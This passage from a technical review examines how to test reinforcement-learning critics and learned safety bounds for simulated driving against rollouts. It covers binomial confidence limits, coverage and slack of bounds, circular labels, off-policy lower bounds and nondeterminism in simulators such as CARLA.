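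Wang and colleagues tested the new controller in 50 trials from each of five starting conditions, and it avoided a collision in 49 or all 50 of the trials from each. By the binomial limits used earlier for crashes, 50 safe trials out of 50 support a safety probability of at least 94.2% with 95% confidence, and 49 out of 50 support at least 90.9%. The trials therefore confirm that the controller met its target in the three cases where the target was 90%. In the two cases where it was 95%, 50 trials were too few to confirm it, even with no collisions.

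### Many continuations from each state

The closest evidence on how far critics' estimates differ from rollout estimates comes from other fields. *Start Classifying* (2026) tested critics for language models that solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The state is a partly written solution, and the return is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value is the probability of a correct answer.

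The experiment estimated the chance of success for 7,680 partial solutions, taken from four points in each of 64 attempts per problem, using 256 continuations of each. The standard error of each estimate is at most 0.03. The estimates required almost two million continuations in total, and the same design with 40-second drives would need about 21,800 hours of simulated traffic.

One critic learned in the usual way, by minimizing squared error. The other output a probability for each of 101 possible values, and its prediction was the mean of that distribution. The second critic's Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a probability forecast, was 19% lower than the first's.

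The difference was largest for partial solutions that were more likely to fail than succeed, where the usual critic had a Brier score of 0.296 and the other critic 0.121. Always predicting one half would have scored at most 0.25, so the usual critic did worse in these states than a constant guess. Even the better critic had some large errors. When the experimenters grouped each critic's predictions by size, the average prediction in the worst group differed from the success rate by 0.30 for the better critic and 0.42 for the usual one.

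All 7,680 partial solutions come from 30 problems, so the effective sample is smaller. Each critic was also trained alongside its own policy, so comparing both with the same reference is fair only if the two policies succeed about equally often. They probably do, since they succeeded in 34.3% and 35.2% of attempts on this contest.

The design of these experiments carries over to driving, as does the finding that a critic can be least accurate in the states where failure is likely. The error sizes should not be carried over, because a language model's critic receives sparse rewards after thousands of steps, while the car in the running example receives a reward every second.

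### One return from each state

Li and colleagues measured critic bias in a StarCraft combat game where several units must fight as a team. They subtracted the discounted return that followed each decision from the critic's prediction and plotted the difference during training. The overestimate grew large under QMIX, an established method for training such teams. Their own method, QSIM, kept it smaller by replacing the highest prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar actions.

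The QSIM paper also proves that its target never exceeds the usual one. A lower target can still be inaccurate, because an average that includes worse actions can fall below the true value. The measured curves are therefore better evidence of accuracy than the theorem, although they show only average bias.

Measurements on physical robots are even harder, because nobody can restart the world from the same state. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks while a person watched and took over when it went wrong. Their correction lowers the critic's target for the poor actions leading up to a takeover. They compared the critic's predictions with the observed return on those stretches, but call the return a diagnostic reference, not the true value.

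| Task | Bias of the standard critic | Bias of the corrected critic |
|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Insert a block | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Pick up an object | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Pick and place | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Assembly | +0.060 | −0.152 |

The standard critic already learned from the lower of two predictions, as in TD3, but its estimates were still too high. At face value, the correction overshot, making the estimates too low in all five tasks and increasing the error in four.

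However, the reference returns are too high because Liu and colleagues used only episodes that ended in success after a human takeover. Leaving out failures raises the average return, and so does the human's help. If success gives a reward of 1 and is 50 steps away, the observed return is 0.36 with their discount factor of 0.98. If the robot alone would succeed only 62.5% of the time, which was its final success rate in assembly, the true value is about 0.23. A perfect critic would then show a bias of −0.14, close to the corrected critic's −0.152 in the table. So the corrected critic may be about right, and the standard critic probably overestimated by more than the table shows.

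The robots' average success rate rose from 58.0% to 82.5%. This doesn't show how accurate the corrected critic was, because the new method also trained the policy directly on the human corrections.

Sorting episodes by outcome can mislead even when the failures are included. In *Start Classifying*, the usual critic's predictions were on average 0.597 too high for failed attempts and 0.227 too low for successful ones. The paper treats this imbalance as a sign of poor calibration. But any critic that is right on average must satisfy

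(share of successes) × (average shortfall on successes) = (share of failures) × (average excess on failures)

and with these two figures the equation holds when 72% of attempts succeed. The imbalance alone therefore doesn't show bias, whereas the comparison with 256 continuations does. For a driving critic, the tester should likewise average over all drives from a state, whether or not they end in a crash.

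### What must match

A critic that is exactly right about its training conditions can appear biased if the rollouts differ from those conditions. In the table, the critic is exactly right in this sense, and the rollouts differ from its training conditions in one respect. The car receives a steady reward of 0.8 per second with a discount factor of 0.95, so its value is 16 unless a row changes that.

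| What differs | Example | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration noise | In training, 5% of actions were random and each cost 0.5 in later reward; the rollouts have no random actions | −0.5 |
| Discount | The rollouts use 0.96 | −4.0 |
| Time limit | The rollouts stop after 40 seconds | +2.1 |
| Traffic settings | The rollouts add a hazard that causes a crash with probability 0.001 per second | +0.3 |
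| Starting states | Half of the rollouts start in dense traffic, where the value is 12, but the tester averages the critic's predictions over open road | +2.0 |

Several of these false errors are larger than the real bias of 1.4 in the earlier example, and more rollouts would only make them look more certain.

Some algorithms add a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, so matching the exploration noise may not be enough. If the critic's predictions include that bonus, the measured returns must include it too.

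If training treats the 40-second limit as the end of all reward, the correct prediction is 13.9 at the start of a drive and 6.4 with 10 seconds left. A critic that does not receive the time as an input can't predict both. Because the correct prediction depends on the time left, a tester who restarts drives in the middle has to restore the clock along with the cars.

A short time limit can also make a dangerous situation look safe. In the CARLA study, a car that starts 120 metres from the crossing at a steady 6 m/s travels only 60 metres in 10 seconds, so it is perfectly safe by the map's definition, no matter how many pedestrians are waiting.

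Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* when they compared path-planning programs in simulated traffic. They counted a collision only if two road users overlapped within 4 seconds. One planned path brought the vehicle to 3.4 metres from another road user, closing at about 4 m/s. It was counted as collision-free, although contact was less than a second away at that speed.

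Rollout results can vary widely with the starting state, even when the policy and simulator stay the same. Wang and colleagues also tested TransFuser, a published neural network that drives using cameras and other sensors. It avoided a collision in 52% of trials that began 120 metres away at 3 m/s, and in 80% of those that began 60 metres away at 2 m/s. A rollout average is therefore a valid reference for a critic's average only if both cover the same set of starting states. Wang and colleagues suggest that TransFuser did badly because its training scenarios differed from the test scenarios, a problem that critics also have when traffic settings change.

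### Circular references

A comparison can also fail because the reference depends on the thing under test. Qi and colleagues found a case of this in the training of their language-model critic. They used *explained variance*, a common measure of a critic's fit:

1 − (variance of target minus prediction)/(variance of target)

The critic's training target was a mixture of the final result and predictions by an earlier version of the same critic. A result n steps later had a weight of 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.00004 at 1,000 steps, so the target that far from the result consisted almost entirely of the critic's own earlier output. Explained variance, which is normally near 1 when predictions are close to the target, quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. With the final result alone as the target, training became steadier and explained variance fell to a believable level.

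Explained variance has two weaknesses as a check on a critic, even when it is computed against real returns. It cannot detect constant bias, so adding 1.4 to every prediction leaves it unchanged. It also stays below 1 for a perfect critic when predictions are compared with single returns, because returns from the same state vary. If values vary between states with a standard deviation of 3, and returns from the same state also vary with a standard deviation of 3, a perfect critic explains half the variance.

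Collision labels can be circular too. Luo and colleagues' FutureRisk score rates how close a finished drive came to a collision. It uses the whole recorded drive and does not predict what a policy will do next, so it is not a critic, but it has the same labelling problem. Luo and colleagues tested it on two simulated driving datasets, DeepAccident and Bench2Drive. They report that Bench2Drive, unlike DeepAccident, has no record of collisions, so they labelled a collision wherever the boxes around two road users overlapped.

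One of the rival methods that Luo and colleagues tested takes as input the time until those boxes overlap. They measured each method by the probability that it gives a random collision a higher risk score than a random safe drive, where guessing gives 0.5. This method scored 0.990 on Bench2Drive but only 0.662 on DeepAccident. Luo and colleagues mark the 0.990 as circular because the method's input determines the label.

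FutureRisk scored 0.793 on DeepAccident and 0.827 on Bench2Drive. Luo and colleagues don't mark the Bench2Drive score as circular, and FutureRisk does not take the overlap time as an input. But the score isn't fully independent, because FutureRisk's training target came from the same overlap test. Luo and colleagues base their claims about collisions on DeepAccident, which is the sounder comparison.

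The overlap test is also a poor substitute for the recorded collisions in DeepAccident, where the time until overlap predicted them with a score of only about 0.65. Luo and colleagues explain that the test compares the boxes only at separate moments, so it can miss a contact. A method could therefore reproduce the test's results perfectly and still miss many collisions.

Suppose a safety critic for driving is trained to treat any gap shorter than one second as a failure, and the tester counts failures in the rollouts by the same rule. Close agreement would show that the critic has learned to predict short gaps, which is useful if short gaps are the quantity of interest. But to check a claimed crash probability, the tester has to count the contacts that the simulator's physics engine records.

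## Experiments that test learned bounds against rollouts

Unlike a critic's prediction, a bound only has to lie on the correct side of the true value. Experiments on bounds therefore measure how often the bounds fail and, when they hold, how far they are from the true value.

### Coverage and slack

Suppose a method gives upper bounds U₁, …, U_N for N cases whose true values are V₁, …, V_N. The cases may be starting states, policies, randomly generated worlds or repeated data sets. Then

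coverage = (number of cases in which Uᵢ ≥ Vᵢ)/N

slack in case i = Uᵢ − Vᵢ

For a lower bound, the inequality and the subtraction are the other way round.

A method can have perfect coverage or zero average slack and still be useless. In the running example, the bound "the value is at least 0" always holds but is uninformative. A critic that is right on average has zero average slack, but it may fail as an upper bound in half of the states.

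Failures also distort the average slack, because slack is negative when a bound fails. Suppose one bound lies 1 above the true value in all 100 states, and another lies 1 above it in 80 states and 1 below it in 20. Their average slacks are 1 and 0.6, so the bound that fails looks tighter. Hanna and colleagues avoided this by averaging only the bounds that held. Such an average leaves out the failures, so it means little unless it is reported with the coverage.

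### What the percentage refers to

A "95% bound" can mean several things, depending on what its designers treat as random.

| Kind of bound | What varies | What 95% means | How rollouts can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on value from recorded drives | The recorded drives | 95% of data sets give a bound below the true value | Collect many data sets and compare each bound with one precise rollout average |
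| Upper bound on loss from demonstrations | The reward function | The bound holds for 95% of the reward functions that could plausibly explain the demonstrations | Draw many true rewards, generate demonstrations for each and measure the loss |
| Learned set of safe states | The starting state | 95% of the states in the set are safe | Draw many states from the set and drive from each |
| Lower limit on the return of one drive | The rollout | 95% of drives from the state return at least this much | Run many drives from the state |

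A good lower bound on the return of a single drive can look bad if it is mistaken for a lower bound on the value, which is the mean return. Suppose returns from a state are normally distributed with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. Then 95% of single drives return more than 12.7. As a lower bound on the value, 12.7 is 3.3 below the true value, whereas a 95% lower bound computed from the average of 400 drives would typically be about 15.8.

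Similarly, a single crash in random traffic doesn't refute a bound on crash probability. A state with a crash probability of 0.5% satisfies the bound "at most 1%", but an average of one drive in 200 from it still ends in a crash. Supporting the bound at that state with 95% confidence takes 299 drives if none crash, and more if any do.

### Supported, refuted or undecided

Rollouts give an interval for the true value, so a test of a bound has three possible outcomes. For a learned upper bound on crash probability, they are

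- supported, if the whole interval lies at or below the bound
- refuted, if the whole interval lies above the bound
- undecided, if the bound lies inside the interval.

If the claimed upper bound on the crash rate is 1%, 14 crashes in 1,000 drives leave the claim undecided, because the 95% binomial interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.3%. With 140 crashes in 10,000 drives, the crash rate is the same, but the interval runs from 1.2% to 1.7%, which refutes the claim. With 70 crashes in 10,000 drives, the interval would run from 0.5% to 0.9%, which supports the claim.

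The number of drives needed to reach a decision depends mostly on how close the bound is to the true crash probability. If that probability is 1.4%, about 3,000 drives give an even chance of refuting the 1% bound. If it is 1.1%, this takes about 39,000. A very tight bound may stay undecided even after as many drives as a tester can feasibly run, and the tester shouldn't count that as a failure.

Some tests skip the interval and record a violation whenever the rollout average falls on the wrong side of the bound. This treats tight bounds unfairly. If a bound equals the true value exactly, the average falls on the wrong side about half the time, and running more drives doesn't help. More generally, if the average is roughly normal, a correct bound seems to fail with probability

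Φ(−slack/standard error)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 16% for a slack of one standard error and 2.3% for two. A method whose bounds hold in every state with a slack of 0.1 would therefore appear to have a coverage of only 84% if each rollout average had a standard error of 0.1. The noise also hides real failures, since a bound that is wrong by one standard error passes 16% of the time.

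The three-outcome test wrongly refutes an exact bound at most 2.5% of the time, because only one end of the 95% interval can cause a refutation. Over many states, the test gives a range for the coverage. For example, if it supports the bound in 70 of 100 states, refutes it in 4 and leaves 26 undecided, the coverage is between 70% and 96%, apart from the effect of a few wrong decisions. More drives from the 26 undecided states would narrow this range.

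### Bounds on policy loss from demonstrations

Brown and Niekum could measure coverage without this noise because their grid worlds were small enough to solve. They bound *policy loss*, the value of the best possible policy minus that of the policy under test. Both values depend on the demonstrator's reward function, which the program is not given.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of terrain or the lane the car is in. The absolute weights must add up to 1, because doubling every reward would double the loss without changing anyone's behaviour. For each candidate reward function, the program works out how likely the demonstrated actions are, using

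P(a|s) = exp(cQ(s,a))/(sum over all actions b of exp(cQ(s,b)))

where Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The constant c describes how reliable the demonstrator is. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and a very large c means nearly perfect choices.

The program then takes a random walk through the possible reward functions (Markov chain Monte Carlo), which visits each in proportion to its probability given the demonstrations. In the grid worlds the walk had 10,000 steps. Discarding the first 100 and keeping every 20th leaves 495 reward functions. For each of these the program computes the loss of the tested policy, and it sorts the losses. The 95th percentile of the losses is the 0.95 *value-at-risk*, a measure from finance. To allow for the limited number of samples N, the bound uses a slightly higher position in the sorted list,

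k = Nα + 1.645√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

For N = 495 and α = 0.95, this gives the 478th smallest loss instead of the 471st.

Brown and Niekum created 200 grid worlds, each with 9 × 9 cells, eight types of terrain and a randomly drawn true reward. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. They generated demonstrations with an optimal policy and compared each bound with the true loss.

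In one comparison, the tested policy came from an older learning algorithm that has its own theoretical guarantee.

| Bound | After 1 demonstration | After 9 demonstrations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 value-at-risk | 0.94 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99 value-at-risk | 1.14 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Older theoretical bound | 142.59 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound's perfect coverage is uninformative here. Rewards in these worlds lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so returns lie between −10 and 10 and policy loss cannot exceed 20. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94, which the new bound reached after one.

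With 200 worlds, an observed coverage of 98% is compatible with a true coverage between about 95% and 99.5%, which fits the intended 95%. The test was favourable, however, because Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution that the program assumes before it sees any demonstrations. If a program's assumptions all hold, the 95th percentile of the plausible losses exceeds the true loss about 95% of the time by construction. The result is therefore mainly evidence that the sampling works, and much weaker evidence of how well the assumptions fit a human demonstrator.

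An experiment tested one of those assumptions by making the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time. With c = 50, the bound often fell below the true loss. Earlier studies had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 was not unusual. With c above 1 and up to 10, the bound had high coverage and was still tighter than a simpler worst-case bound. The average slack kept shrinking as c rose, so choosing c by slack alone would have favored 50 over the values that gave high coverage.

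The bound also has to hold for bad policies. Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy and changed its action to a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, coverage fell as the number of changes grew, except for the very cautious 0.99 bound. After nine demonstrations, coverage stayed above 95% even for the worst policies.

### Ranking three highway policies

In the driving experiment, the car moved faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and had to change lanes to avoid other cars. It could also leave the road on either side. The reward could depend on six features, one for each lane, one for each roadside and one for a collision. The program received one 100-step demonstration, in which the car avoided collisions, stayed on the road and changed lanes at random.

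Brown and Niekum compared their bound with a *feature-count bound*, which is the largest difference, for any single feature, between the discounted time that the demonstrator and the tested policy spend with that feature active. Since the absolute reward weights add up to 1, the worst possible reward function puts all the weight on the feature with the largest difference. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

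| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-risk bound on loss | Feature-count bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The value-at-risk bound ranked the policies correctly, while the feature-count bound ranked the safest policy, which prefers the right lane, last. The demonstrator used all three lanes, so this policy's lane features differ a lot from the demonstration's. The collision feature is active for far fewer steps, so it differs less, even for a policy that hits other cars on purpose. The value-at-risk bound avoids this mistake because reward functions that penalize driving on the right but not collisions explain the demonstration poorly.

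Without a true reward for the highway, the experiment provides evidence only about ranking and can't show whether 0.85 was above or below the true loss. The ranking evidence is also limited, because a random order of three policies is correct one time in six and the two better policies were only 0.24 apart. How often the order was correct in a single repetition can't be determined from the averages.

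A coverage test on the highway would need a known reward, demonstrations generated from it, and rollouts to measure the loss. Rollouts would easily give the tested policy's value. The best possible policy's value is harder to estimate because the experiment used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that may not find the best policy. Rollouts of a policy that falls short would understate the best value and therefore the loss. If the measured loss still exceeded the bound by more than sampling error, the bound would be wrong, but otherwise the bound might appear to hold only because the reference policy was poor.

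In a follow-up, *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) use the bound to choose which states to ask the demonstrator about. They compute the value-at-risk for each starting state, ask what to do in the state where it is highest, and stop when it falls below a chosen threshold for every state. In small grid worlds, this reduced the true loss faster than asking about random states. They also tested the method on a three-lane highway with two other cars, using a keyboard to drive the demonstrations themselves. As the number of demonstrations grew, the questions shifted to rarer situations that the earlier drives had not covered.

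That highway had no true reward either, so its results again don't measure coverage. Coverage matters more for the stopping rule than it did for ranking, because the program uses the bound alone to determine when it has learned enough. The rule also needs a stronger guarantee, since a bound that holds with 95% probability at each state separately may have more than a 5% chance of failing in at least one state.

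### Counting violations in a learned safe set

Another kind of learned bound encloses the states from which the car can avoid a collision. *DeepReach*, a method by Bansal and Tomlin, trains a neural network to predict the closest approach to a collision under the best possible steering. States where the prediction is above zero form the learned safe set. *DeepReach* (2020) warns that prediction errors are inevitable and make safety guarantees difficult.

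Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, corrected such sets with rollouts. Write Ṽ(x) for the network's prediction at state x. The program works as follows:

1. Draw N random states from the current safe set.
2. Drive from each of them with the steering policy that the network implies.
3. If any drive ends in a collision, find the highest Ṽ(x) among the colliding states, call it δ, and shrink the set to states with Ṽ(x) > δ.
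4. Repeat with new states until a whole batch is free of collisions.

Their test systems contain no random traffic, so one drive settles whether the policy is safe from a given state. Only the choice of state is random. The published guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the final set is unsafe, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 75,683 states per batch.

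The experiment used a simulated car that moves at 0.6 m/s and has to steer around a circle with a radius of 25 cm. The network was trained for only 8,000 rounds instead of the usual 100,000, to test whether the method could compensate for a poor network. The program needed four iterations and ended with δ = 0.37, so it kept only states for which the network predicted that the car would clear the circle by more than 37 cm.

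A single bad prediction can make this method throw away a large part of the set. If the network is confidently wrong about one unusual state, δ jumps to that state's prediction and every state with a lower one goes too, however safe it is. In Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, the tester instead fixes the set, draws N states from it, counts the k states that lead to a collision, and chooses ε so that

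sum from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) × εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states out of N. The smallest ε that satisfies this condition is the upper limit of a one-sided binomial interval, the same kind used for crash counts. With no collisions, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the condition requires 36,823 states, about half as many as the earlier formula.

The main example has three cars that must not come within 0.25 of each other, with one policy steering all three. In 3,684,118 rollouts from the learned safe set, 731 ended in a collision, a rate of 0.0198%. With 90% confidence, at most 0.021% of the set is unsafe. At a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, that limit rises only to about 0.027%.

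Allowing some collisions made the certified set much larger. Under the earlier rule, the set had a volume of 0.56 and was guaranteed to be at most 0.001% unsafe. Accepting an unsafe share of up to 0.026% raised the volume by 45%, to 0.81. A safe set's volume indicates how loose the bound is, because a loose bound leaves out many safe states.

The tiny β lets a tester try many thresholds on the same rollouts and keep the best one. Even after a million thresholds, the total risk of being misled is at most 10⁻¹⁰ when β = 10⁻¹⁶. With β = 0.05, trying just a handful would make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

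Lin and Bansal also derived the guarantee from *conformal prediction*, a general method that sets error limits by ranking a new case among held-out ones. Here, the share of the set from which the policy is safe follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Requiring this share to be at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − β gives the same binomial formula. Counting violations in fresh rollouts therefore tests a safe set with either guarantee.

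When a learned set is too poor to certify, rollouts can also help repair it. Lin and Bansal retrained the network to predict the closest approach that the policy actually achieved in simulation, weighting pessimistic errors a thousandth as much as optimistic ones. They then looked for the largest set with an unsafe share of at most 0.01%. Retraining enlarged this set by 2.3% for the three cars and by 9.6% for a simulated rocket landing. In a harder landing task with no-go zones, no set met the limit before retraining, but one with a volume of 0.19 did afterwards. The final count must use rollouts that played no part in the retraining, just as a critic needs separate test drives.

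The guarantee covers the set as a whole, not each state in it. Unsafe states may well lie close together, for example where one car is squeezed between the other two. If cars in actual use started from those states 100 times as often as the random sampling did, the 0.021% limit would rise to 2.1%.

Random traffic would also mean that one drive per state gives the average crash rate over the set rather than the share of unsafe states. About 0.5% of drives would crash if every state had a crash probability of 0.5%, or if 5% of states had a crash probability of 10% and the rest had none. A bound of 1% at every state is true in the first case and false in the second, and only repeated drives from the same states can distinguish the two.

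### Lower bounds from recorded drives

A tester may want a lower bound on a new policy's value before it is allowed to drive. The tester then has to use data from an older policy and correct for the difference. If π is the new policy and μ the old one, importance sampling multiplies the return of each recorded drive by the product of the ratios π(a|s)/μ(a|s) over all its steps. The variance of this product, like that of the weights for altered traffic, easily grows exponentially with the length of the drive, as Jiang and Li (2016) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. If the new policy can be twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 40 steps, the largest possible weight is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A strict bound such as Hoeffding's depends on that maximum, so it is useless here. According to Jiang and Li, strict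 intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, and people use normal approximations instead.

Their own estimator reduces the variance with a critic. Working backwards from the end of the drive, it computes

D(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + γD(t + 1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

where ρ_t is the ratio π/μ at step t, Q̂ is the critic's prediction for the recorded action and V̂ its average prediction over the new policy's actions. The estimate starts from the critic's prediction and corrects it by the weighted error. Suppose only one decision matters, the ratio is 2, the recorded return is 13, and the critic predicted 14 for the action and 13.8 on average. Plain importance sampling turns this drive into an estimate of 26. The new formula gives 13.8 + 2 × (13 − 14), or 11.8. A bad critic makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the critic learned from other drives.

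A *bootstrap* can turn either estimate into an approximate lower bound. The program draws n drives with replacement from the n recorded ones, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The 100th smallest result is the 95% lower bound. The bootstrap is much less pessimistic than Hoeffding's inequality because it uses only the returns that occurred, but for the same reason its bound isn't guaranteed to hold when data is limited. For example, if no recorded drive contains a crash, no resampled set will contain one either.

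Rollouts can test whether such bounds hold as often as their stated confidence level implies. Hanna and colleagues did this for Mountain Car and for a task in which an agent steers between cliffs. They ran the new policy 1,000,000 times to estimate its true value. In Mountain Car, returns lie between −100 and 0, so the standard error of that average is at most 0.05. They then used the old policy to generate 400 separate sets of drives for Mountain Car and 100 for the cliff task. They computed a 95% lower bound from each set and counted how often the bound exceeded the estimate from the rollouts.

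The experiments compared importance sampling with two methods that use a learned model. One fits a model to the recorded drives and runs the new policy inside it. The other uses the model only to reduce the variance of importance sampling, much as Jiang and Li use a critic. Both gave tighter bounds from less data than importance sampling alone, and their error rates were generally near or below the allowed 5%. With only two recorded drives, error rates could exceed 5%.

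The precision of these error rates depends on the number of data sets, and the million rollouts don't improve it. If 20 of 400 bounds fail, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 8%. If 5 of 100 fail, it runs from about 2% to 11%, so the cliff experiment could not distinguish a proper 95% bound from one that fails 10% of the time.

Hanna and colleagues also found that the scale of the returns can make a bound unsafe. Most importance weights are close to zero, so a typical estimate from limited data is too close to zero. If all returns are negative, zero is better than anything the policy can achieve, so the bound tends to be too high. Rescaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1 makes zero the worst possible result, so the same error makes the bound cautious. Their preliminary bounds, computed without rescaling, were overconfident.

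Importance sampling fails if the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, because a drive gets a weight of zero if the old policy ever acted differently. Hanna and colleagues recommend the purely model-based method for such policies. This reintroduces model error, which more recorded data won't remove if the model cannot represent the car's true motion. Because the bound then comes from rollouts in a learned simulator, checking it against the original simulator tests both the learned model and the statistical method.

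### A lower bound that decides when to update a driving policy

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, built a bound of this kind into the training of a simulated car. Ordinary reinforcement learning can replace a good policy with a worse one, so their program accepts a new policy only if a 90% lower bound on its value exceeds the estimated value of the current one. In each round, the program records 39 drives with the current policy, trains on a third and keeps the rest to test the new policy. It computes the lower bound from importance-weighted returns, using a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew.

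Hu and colleagues combined two commercial simulators, Vissim for the traffic and PreScan for the vehicle's motion. They tested the car in two emergencies, a truck cutting in from 15 metres ahead and another car braking hard 10 metres ahead, and on a congested three-lane freeway. They compared the method with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and with a rule-based driver. They measured success over 100 test drives, counting each drive finished without a collision.

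| Scenario | Gain in return over PPO | Gain in success rate over PPO | Gain in success rate over rule-based driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck cuts in | 44.7% | 20 points | 73 points |
| Car ahead brakes | 108.2% | none | 100 points |
| Congested freeway | 64.4% | 21 points | 10 points |

The new policy had no collisions in either emergency. By the zero-crash rule, 100 drives without a crash are still consistent with a crash probability of up to about 3%. The freeway success rate measures the learned policy and the rule-based driver together, because a safety check switches to the rule-based driver whenever the learned policy looks worse.

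These results show that the trained car drove well, but not that the lower bound had 90% coverage. Hu and colleagues report returns and success rates, but not how often the bound exceeded a policy's true value. That frequency is worth measuring because their program scales returns to lie between −1 and 1, so weights near zero pull the estimate towards the middle of the range rather than the bottom. For a policy with a below-average return, this pulls the estimate upwards, which is the unsafe direction that Hanna and colleagues warn about, although the effect is small if the new policy barely differs from the old one.

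The comparison also uses a plain estimate for the current policy, and the 90% figure doesn't account for that estimate's sampling error. Some of that error cancels because both numbers come from the same drives. When the program rejects a policy, it reuses the old test drives for the next candidate, which gives later candidates extra chances to pass by luck.

Even a bound with exactly 90% coverage would not guarantee steady improvement over a long training run. If each accepted update had an independent 10% chance of being a mistake, the chance of ten real improvements in a row would be 35%. Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic based on their learning curves, which rise much more steadily than PPO's.

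They also trained with confidence levels of 70% and 80%, and found that a higher level led to fewer updates and steadier progress. This doesn't establish that the bound is reliable, because a bound that claimed 90% coverage but achieved only 75% would have the same effect, as long as raising the confidence level made it stricter. To check the real coverage, a tester could freeze each new policy at the moment of the decision to accept or reject it, run a few thousand fresh drives with it, and apply the three-outcome test to its bound. The tester should include rejected policies, since the accepted ones were selected for high bounds, some of which were high by luck. Repeating the training with different random seeds would supply enough decisions to estimate the coverage.

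## What repeated runs of the same simulator show

A simulator should produce the same drive every time a tester runs the same policy in the same scenario with the same *seed* (the number that starts the random number generator), but many driving simulators don't. The sampling formulas still work with this unintended variation, though the average may no longer be the value the tester wants.

### Intended and unintended variation

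*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) separates intended from unintended variation. Intended variation comes from random choices that the designers programmed, such as whether a lorry brakes hard. The value should reflect this variation because the braking probabilities are part of the simulated traffic. Unintended variation comes from bugs, or from components such as the rendering engine that nobody meant to be random, and doesn't correspond to anything on a road.

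A tester can measure unintended variation by running every seed twice. If G₁ and G₂ are the two returns for one seed, half the average of (G₁ − G₂)² over all seeds estimates the unintended variance. If this estimate is 0.4 and returns across different seeds have a variance of 4, the seed accounts for 90% of the variance.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which was built for games, where speed matters more than repeatability. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews the possible causes of variation between repeated runs.

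Physics timing can make repeated runs of the same simulator differ. Many games set the length of the next physics step to the time the last image took to draw, so the steps are longer when the computer is busy. A car at 20 m/s moves 1 metre in a step of 0.05 seconds and 2 metres in a step of 0.1 seconds, which changes where the engine checks for contact. A fixed step length removes this problem.

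In asynchronous mode, the simulator keeps running while the policy computes its next action. If the action arrives 0.1 seconds late, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels another 2 metres before it responds. In synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the action, so a slow computer makes the simulation take longer but shouldn't change the drive.

Computers round after each addition, so 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on which pair they add first. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding gives the same result every time if the order stays the same, but processors that share work among many cores don't guarantee the order. A tiny difference can then grow when one car brakes slightly later and another takes the gap.

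The traffic manager, which steers the surrounding cars, needs its own seed. In CARLA the tester must also switch on its deterministic mode.

### Centimetres of variation in CARLA

Chance and colleagues measured the variation at a simulated T-junction, in synchronous mode with fixed steps of 0.05 seconds. Cars and pedestrians followed programmed paths, with no driving policy involved. The researchers ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times and used other programs to load the processors by up to 95%. They then calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position at each moment across repeats. The table gives the largest standard deviation in each scenario.

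| Scenario | All data | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With both restrictions, every scenario stayed within the chosen tolerance of 1 cm. About five seconds after the collision with the pedestrian, even the uninvolved car began to vary between runs. Ending each drive at the first crash, as in the running example, avoids this.

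Other settings helped less. Unreal's own options for determinism made no significant difference in preliminary tests. Giving the simulator a higher priority than other programs reduced the variation under load but did not eliminate it, and tying the simulator to one processor core reduced the variation by only 2%.

A check with few repeats can miss the problem. In one early test, 997 of 1,000 repeats were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, 74% of batches of 100 repeats would contain no such deviation.

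### When the same test passes and fails

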